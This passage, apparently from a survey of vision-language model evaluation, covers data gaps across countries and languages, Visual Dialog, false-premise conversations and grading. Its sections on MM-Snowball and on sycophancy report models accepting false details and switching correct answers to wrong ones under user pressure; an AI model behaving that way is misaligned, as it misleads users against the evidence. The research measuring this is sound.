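In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used English captions that mention a place to estimate where the pictures in three large training collections come from. They covered 20 common subjects, such as houses and flags. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada supplied 48.0% of these pictures, African countries 3.8% and South American countries 1.8%. A country's share correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82).

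These figures make a lack of images a plausible cause, but they don't show how much it lowers accuracy. Poorer countries may also have more objects that the models can't recognize and less text in their languages. Only training models on different mixtures of images would separate these effects.

Training on more suitable data can help a great deal. ALBEF did far better on VizWiz after fine-tuning on VizWiz than after fine-tuning on the much larger VQA v2, partly because it learned which answers count as correct on VizWiz. JEEM's results are less encouraging for regional data, since the five Arabic-capable models had all trained on Arabic data and still did worse than GPT-4o. But much of that data was translated from English, and the models differ from GPT-4o in many other ways.

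Basu and colleagues found that including Spanish captions is a simple way to change the mixture of countries. South American countries account for 26.4% of the country mentions in Spanish captions, compared with 1.8% in English ones. But more pictures of a country didn't always mean more varied ones, so a developer would have to check for variety as well as quantity.

Some objects are missing from the lists that researchers use to label pictures. Nwatu and colleagues searched the label lists of seven well-known datasets for the 100 rarest objects, such as the calabash, in their relabelled version of Dollar Street. COCO's list included two of them, and 34 were in none of the seven lists.

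Results by subject also suggest that models lack local knowledge. In CVQA, LLaVA scored 58.9% on English questions about people and everyday life but 45.4% on questions about food. *Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens* (2026) tested VLMs on Bengali culture in several languages and dialects. It found much larger differences between subjects than between languages, and concluded that missing cultural knowledge is the main obstacle. But questions about some subjects may be harder in every country, so comparing a model's answers about two pictures of the same kitchen with different stoves would give stronger evidence.

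Some of the topics that Dollar Street uses to label its photos don't fit the objects shown. It files a straw mat under "bed" and a clay pot for keeping food cool under "refrigerator". A model that doesn't call the mat a bed is marked wrong, even though it may have recognized the mat correctly. By an automatic estimate, the topic didn't match the object in about 38% of cases.

Nwatu and colleagues changed only the text, replacing "bed", for example, with "object that provides a place to sleep". This narrowed the gap between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 points for CLIP and 11 for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind.

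The new descriptions also made CLIP less accurate overall, so the narrower gap alone doesn't show that it improved on photographs from poorer homes. For the prompt "object that cleans dishes", for example, it returned dishes and cutlery. There is better evidence of improvement with prompts that gave both the name and the function, such as "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils". With these, CLIP found many more of the photographs from poorer homes and only slightly fewer of those from richer ones.

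CVQA asks each question in both English and a local language, which directly tests whether translation causes the errors. On average, GPT-4o scored about a point lower in the local languages than in English, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored slightly higher. Translation therefore can't explain most of these two models' errors, although an average over 31 languages may hide large losses in a few of them.

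The language of the text inside a picture also affects accuracy. *MInfoVisQA* (2026) uses versions of the same charts and tables in 24 languages. With the questions in English, changing the language in the picture lowered GPT-6-Astra's score by 3.0 points and MiniMax-M3's by 11.2, even on questions whose answers need no translation. The ranking of the models changes when a question counts as correct only if the model gets it right in all 24 languages, so the model with the best average isn't always the most dependable across languages.

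A shortage of text may contribute to these losses. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026) tested how well models match images with captions in different languages, which again is not VQA. Accuracy was lowest in Azerbaijani, the lowest-resource language tested. Of the language features it examined, the amount of web text predicted accuracy best, with an average correlation of 0.56.

Annotators can get local things wrong as well. Kadaoui and colleagues showed annotators from all four countries a picture of Omani halwa, a Gulf dessert, and only the Emirati recognised it. The Jordanian mistook it for a similar sweet called karawya, and the Egyptian and the Moroccan described a chocolate dessert. If one of these three had written the official answer, a model that correctly answered "Omani halwa" would have been marked wrong.

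Using a VLM as the judge may not solve this, because models are less accurate about some countries' standards than others. *ValueGround* (2026) tests whether models can choose the picture that fits a given country's values, which differs from ordinary VQA. Six models averaged 68.8% for the United States and 58.1% for Mexico. A safer check is to have several people from each country grade the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. JEEM's human ratings of descriptions came close to this, but only one person rated each description, so some differences between countries may reflect how strict the raters were.

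## From single questions to conversations about images

Most of the tests so far ask one question about each image. A chat system also has to handle follow-up questions. After "What animal is this?", a user may ask "Is it dangerous?", and the system must work out from the conversation what "it" means. The function f(V, Q) = A therefore gains a third input:

f(V, H_t, Q_t) = A_t,

where Q_t is the question in turn t, A_t is its answer, and H_t is the history, meaning everything the user and the system said before.

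The conversation history can also become a shortcut. If the system has called a cheetah a leopard, the word "leopard" is now part of its input, and it can answer the next question from that word without using the picture. A false statement by the user can have the same effect.

### Visual Dialog: ten questions about a hidden photograph

In *Visual Dialog*, Das, Kottur and colleagues (2016) turned VQA into a conversation. They paired crowd workers and gave both a one-line caption, but showed the photograph to only one. The other asked ten questions to picture the scene. The first large release has about 1.2 million questions on 123,000 photographs. Because the questioners couldn't see the photographs, they often asked about things that weren't there. "Yes" makes up 47% of the yes/no answers, compared with 61% in the original VQA dataset.

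In the test, a model receives the photograph, the caption, the earlier questions with their human answers, and a new question. It then ranks 100 candidate answers, including the human answer, answers to 50 similar questions and the 30 most popular answers. One measure is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the human answer. If a model ranks the human answer first, second and tenth on three questions, its MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/10) / 3, or 0.53.

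Das and colleagues removed the image, the history (which includes the caption) or both to see how much each contributes. Agarwal, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *History for Visual Dialog*, later did much the same with a stronger network. The table shows how often people and networks ranked the human answer first.

| | Question only (%) | Question and history (%) | Question and image (%) | All three (%) |
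|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25.1 | 30.3 | 46.1 | 48.0 |
| Simple network, 2016 | 41.2 | 41.8 | 43.3 | 43.8 |
| Stronger network, 2020 | – | 45.2 | 46.0 | 51.1 |

The people ranked only ten candidates, nine of which were those a network had ranked highest, so their scores are not comparable with the networks' scores. How far each score fell when something was removed is still informative. Without the image, the people's score fell by 17.7 points, the 2016 network's by 2.1 and the 2020 network's by 5.9.

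Removing the earlier conversation lowered people's scores by 1.9 points and the 2020 network's by 5.2. To find out how many questions depend on that conversation, Agarwal and colleagues showed crowd workers 885 questions with their images but without the earlier exchanges. The workers needed the conversation for only 11% of the questions. Although 38% of the questions in the dataset contain a pronoun, many of these are like "Is it sunny?", where "it" doesn't refer to anything mentioned earlier.

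Access to the history raised the network's score from 41.7% to 47.6% on the 97 questions that needed it. These were 11% of the questions, so a six-point gain on them would raise the overall score by only about 0.7 points. Most of the 5.2-point overall gain must therefore come from questions that people could answer without the history.

Phrasing probably explains part of this. The candidate answers may include both "yes" and "yes it is", but only one matches the human answer. Das and colleagues found that earlier answers helped people recognise the answerer's usual phrasing. A network can learn to recognise it too, which raises its score without improving its understanding of the photograph or the conversation. *Two Causal Principles for Improving Visual Dialog* (2019) argues that the conversation history should not feed directly into the part of a model that produces the answer, which would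 make the answerer's phrasing harder to learn.

In *Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue*, Massiceti, Dokania and colleagues (2018) removed both the image and the conversation history. They averaged the word vectors of each question and each answer, then looked for projections that made matching questions and answers correlate as strongly as possible. Their program ranked the candidate answers by their similarity to the question. Fitting it took two seconds, compared with more than two days for one of the neural networks. Its average rank for the human answer was 16.2, slightly better than the 17.1 of a 2016 network that used the image, the history and the question.

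The dataset's creators objected in *Response to "Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue"* (Das, Parikh and Batra, 2019), pointing out that the program did well only on mean rank. It put the human answer first for 16.8% of the questions, compared with 42.3% for the same 2016 network and 23.6% for a baseline that ranks answers by how common they are. A few very bad rankings can greatly affect mean rank. Ranks of 1, 1, 1 and 61 have the same mean as four ranks of 16, but their MRR is 0.75 instead of 0.06. The result therefore doesn't show that the image is useless, although both sides accept that a model can get a fairly high score from the question alone.

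*Grounded Agreement Games* (2019) calls Visual Dialog a modest step beyond single questions, because only the person asking keeps the conversation going. The test also gives the model the human answers to earlier questions, so its own mistakes cannot affect later turns. The best network from 2016 ranked the human answer among its top five in 7.0 of 10 turns. Its first failure came in turn 3.2 on average, close to what independent mistakes at that rate would produce.

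### False details that later turns repeat

Massiceti and colleagues also asked early chat demos about things that weren't in the picture. For a photograph of a man and a woman in front of a mural, the answer to "How old is the baby?" was "About 2 years old". Current systems can still accept such false premises and build on them.

In *MM-Snowball*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with six-turn conversations about real photographs. They listed facts about each photograph and made one false, for example by changing a cheetah to a leopard. A simulated user then asked about the false detail as if it were true. They tested 11 models on 2,000 conversations. GPT-5 graded the answers, and the table gives the accuracy of four models.

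| Turn | What the user asks about | GPT-5 (%) | GLM-4.6V (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | Kimi K2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the picture shows | 68.0 | 68.3 | 62.3 | 65.1 |
| 2 | Finer details and positions | 39.0 | 42.2 | 35.0 | 37.5 |
| 3 | The false detail, named openly | 46.7 | 32.6 | 51.0 | 61.3 |
| 4 | The false detail, called "it" or "they" | 51.9 | 23.3 | 24.3 | 59.5 |
| 5 | What follows from the false detail | 49.4 | 10.4 | 10.6 | 65.2 |
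| 6 | The picture again, after "look closely" | 77.8 | 75.7 | 74.4 | 76.4 |

These models' scores are within six points of each other in turn 1, but range from 10% to 65% in turn 5. GLM-4.6V had the highest score of all 11 models in turn 1, but got nine in ten answers wrong in turn 5.

Mistakes also cluster within conversations. GPT-5 answered turns 3, 4 and 5 all correctly in 23% of the conversations, compared with the 12% expected if its mistakes were independent. This may be because a model keeps using a false detail once it has accepted it, although some false details may also be harder to notice in every turn.

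Each turn uses a different kind of question, so the fall in accuracy does not measure only the effect of the earlier turns. Asking the turn-5 question on its own would help separate that effect from the effect of the question type. Jiang and colleagues take the recovery in turn 6 as a sign that the models still have the visual information but that the text suppresses it. However, GPT-5 scored ten points higher in turn 6 than in turn 1, so the last question may be easier, or the phrase "look closely" may be a clue that something is wrong.

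Jiang and colleagues tried to reduce the errors by computing a model's predictions twice, with and without the history. They then combined the two:

final scores = (1 − α) · scores with history + α · scores without history,

where α is larger when the image strongly changes the prediction. Together with a step that feeds visual features back into the model when it is uncertain, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy in turn 5 from 3.15% to 3.50%, or by seven answers out of 2,000. One possible reason for the small gain is that the question in turn 5 can itself repeat the false detail, so ignoring the history doesn't remove it.

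### When the user disagrees

A user may also dispute a correct answer. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the evidence. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Talked Out of the Truth* with 462 questions about clocks, pathology images, mathematical figures and social stereotypes. For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly without pressure. They then suggested a wrong answer, either in the same message as the question or after the model had answered. They phrased the suggestion in five ways: as a bare statement, a belief, a firm conviction, the view of an authority, or the view of other people. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong answer.

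| Model | All five ways, same message (%) | All five ways, after answering (%) | Bare statement, same message (%) | Bare statement, after answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 43.4 | 44.0 | 78.9 | 68.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 51.2 | 60.4 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.0 | 23.6 | 30.8 | 40.3 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6 | 54.5 | 66.8 | 58.4 |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 36.9 | 10.8 | 52.7 | 31.3 |

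The bare statement was the most effective on average, and expressing firm conviction was among the least effective for every model except Mistral Small 4. Some switches could be random, since a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. But Grok switched only 1.0% of the time when the user cited an authority after it had answered, so chance explains little of its 31.3% switch rate.

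Islam and colleagues also gave models back the reasoning they had written before the pressure. On the mathematical questions, this corrected 79.2% of the answers that the pressure had made wrong. The result suggests that the pressure changes the answer by changing the reasoning, although the restored reasoning may already have contained the answer.

In this experiment the user is always wrong, so a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score. A useful assistant should also accept a true correction. Pi, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel*, therefore measured two rates on yes/no questions:

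- **Sycophancy rate:** the share of initially right answers that become wrong after a false opinion.
- **Correction rate:** the share of initially wrong answers that become right after a true opinion.

Researchers compared several versions of Qwen2-VL-7B. One was fine-tuned to keep the right answer when the user gave misleading instructions. Another was trained to describe the image, decide whether the user's remark was misleading or corrective, and then answer. They also prompted the original model to follow these steps without further training.

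The last two columns apply the measured rates to 1,000 answers that users dispute. They show how many more answers are right after the dispute than before it, depending on how often the users are right.

| Version | Sycophancy rate (%) | Correction rate (%) | Net change, users right half the time | Net change, users right a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.0 | 34.4 | +107 | −83 |
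| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.6 | 6.2 | +28 | +1 |
| Fine-tuning with reflection | 3.5 | 28.9 | +127 | −2 |
| Prompt to reflect, no training | 35.1 | 60.0 | +125 | −256 |

Ordinary fine-tuning has by far the lowest sycophancy rate, but mostly because it made the model less likely to change its answers, whether right or wrong. The correction rate fell from 34.4% to 6.2%. If users are right half the time, this version benefits least from their objections. Training with reflection preserves most of the correction rate but makes answering take about three and a half times as long.

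Yes/no questions make true corrections too easy to accept. If the model says "yes" and the user says that this is wrong, the model can switch to "no" without looking at the image again. In *EchoBench* (2025), a test with medical images, the user first asks the model to think again, then says that the answer is completely wrong, and names the right answer only in the third turn. More accurate models corrected more of their mistakes before the user named the answer. The willingness to accept the named answer did not simply rise with sycophancy, so the two need to be measured separately.

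A good test would raise the same objection after right and wrong answers, offer more than two answer options, and report how often the model changes its answer in each case. SycoBench-600, a text-only test described in *FIGS* (2026), already measures how often models give in and how selectively they accept corrections. *FIGS* adds that a reply can acknowledge a user's concern without endorsing a false claim, so graders should not count politeness as giving in.

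Models may also be more easily persuaded to change their answers when the information comes from an image than when it comes from text. Pi and colleagues replaced images with text descriptions that contained the answer. GPT-4o changed 12.4% of its answers in response to user opinions when it had the image and 7.5% when it had the description.

### Irrelevant text in the prompt

Text unrelated to an image can still change a model's answer about it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, tested this by adding random Wikipedia passages to yes/no questions. They either placed the passage after the question or introduced it as a caption "possibly related to the image". The table shows the share of answers that changed on POPE, the test of absent objects, and on MME, which covers a wider range of visual tasks.

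| Model | MME, passage alone (%) | MME, as a possible caption (%) | POPE, passage alone (%) | POPE, as a possible caption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 9.0 | 9.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 20.5 | 33.4 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.3 | 42.0 | 2.6 | 11.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 7.8 | 7.9 | 4.8 | 4.1 |

The introduction affects Qwen2-VL-7B far more than the passage itself does. Nearly all of the model's changed answers on MME went from "yes" to "no", perhaps because the passage describes something that isn't in the picture.

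Wang and colleagues explain the changes with the decision margin,

m = log P(yes) − log P(no),

which is positive when the model prefers "yes". If m₀ is the margin without the passage, the margin with it is approximately

m_c = a · m₀ + b.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE with the passage alone, a is 0.55 and b is −1.05. The factor a shrinks the margin, which lowers the model's confidence in its original answer, and b shifts the margin towards "no". If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, an original margin of 1.5 corresponds to an 82% probability of "yes". The new margin is 0.55 × 1.5 − 1.05 = −0.23, which lowers that probability to 44% and changes the answer to "no". The answer stays "yes" only if the original margin is above 1.05 / 0.55 = 1.91, a probability of 87%.

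The model's attention mechanism may explain the straight-line relation. It divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens, so extra text leaves less for the image and the question and adds its own contribution. This explanation assumes the original tokens otherwise keep their relative weights, and Wang and colleagues don't regard it as complete. They reversed the formula to recover the original margins, which undid more than half of the changes on all four benchmarks they used.

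This effect can make a model look better on a test that counts only hallucinations. With the possible caption, the share of present objects that Qwen2-VL-7B recognised in POPE's images fell from 81% to 61%. The share of absent objects it reported seeing also fell, from about 5% to 2%, as calculated from the published figures.

Wang and colleagues found a similar relation when the extra text was an unrelated dialogue history. A linear fit explained 75% to 85% of the variation in the margins, so earlier turns may shift an answer even if they contain no false claims about the image.

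### What single questions predict about conversations

Some weaknesses in answering single questions carry over to conversations. A model that cannot read a label when asked a single question is unlikely to read it in a conversation. If an upload fails and the model describes the missing image anyway, the invented description becomes part of the conversation history. Reliance on priors also carries over, because a model more easily accepts a false detail that fits those priors.

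A low score on single questions may therefore predict a model's performance later in a conversation better than a high score does. In MM-Snowball, the six models that scored below 62% in turn 1 all scored below 18% in turn 5. The five that scored above 62% in turn 1 ranged from 10% to 65% in turn 5. Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between scores in the two turns is about 0.56, but with so few models this could be due to chance.

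The same false suggestion can have a different effect when it comes after a model's answer instead of with the question. In the experiment by Islam and colleagues, the order of the five models was similar in both cases. But Grok's average switching rate was 26 points lower when the suggestion came after its answer, while Claude's was 11 points higher. A developer would therefore have to test both situations.

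Other parts of a conversation have no counterpart in ordinary VQA:

- **Long answers:** A one-word answer contains one claim, while a paragraph may contain ten, some of them true. FairLens found only a loose link between bias in multiple-choice answers and in free text. In a preliminary test by Wang and colleagues, irrelevant text led models to write shorter descriptions that focused on the most obvious objects, an effect that yes/no accuracy doesn't measure.
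- **Clarifying questions:** If a photograph shows two women and the user asks "What colour is her coat?", the best reply may be to ask which woman they mean. A VQA test would mark this wrong. Visual Dialog has no examples of such replies either, because its answerers were not allowed to ask questions.
- **Memory:** Visual Dialog has ten turns and MM-Snowball six, all about one photograph. Good results on these tests don't show that a system will remember a detail after a hundred turns or keep several images apart.

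### Grading open answers

Ranking a fixed list of candidates avoids grading free text, but it can reward evasive answers. Visual Dialog later adopted normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives credit for every acceptable candidate, with more credit for those near the top of the list. When Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned their 2020 network on human ratings of the candidates, its NDCG rose from 60.3 to 72.2, but the share of questions for which it ranked the human answer first fell from 51.1% to 26.9%. On the 97 questions that needed the dialogue history, it ranked an answer like "I can't tell" first at least 13% of the time. NDCG can reward such an answer even when the photograph shows the answer, though it is a good response when the photograph doesn't.

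Recent studies usually have a model grade the answers, which brings its own problems. In MM-Snowball, GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. Its grades correlated with those of three human experts at above 0.85, but this doesn't rule out a small bias towards its own answers. Islam and colleagues used two of their five tested models as judges and a third to break ties. They found no systematic preference for the judges' own model families, but the two main judges disagreed on at least one label in about a fifth of cases.

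A judge also needs information about the image that the tested model received. Ahmed and colleagues gave their judge a caption of that image so that it wouldn't penalise an accurate description of a wrong image, but a caption may omit the detail in dispute. People don't always agree on the right label either. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 replies when the model received a wrong image of the same general kind, compared with 13 of 140 when the image was blank. The judge's agreement with people is therefore hardest to interpret when the wrong image is of the same kind, which is also when its help would be most useful.

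Both sides of the dispute over Visual Dialog suggested testing whether a conversation helps someone complete a task. In their reply, Das and colleagues proposed having people talk to a system to reach a goal, such as understanding their surroundings. This would measure how useful the whole conversation is without grading each answer, but they noted that it is expensive.
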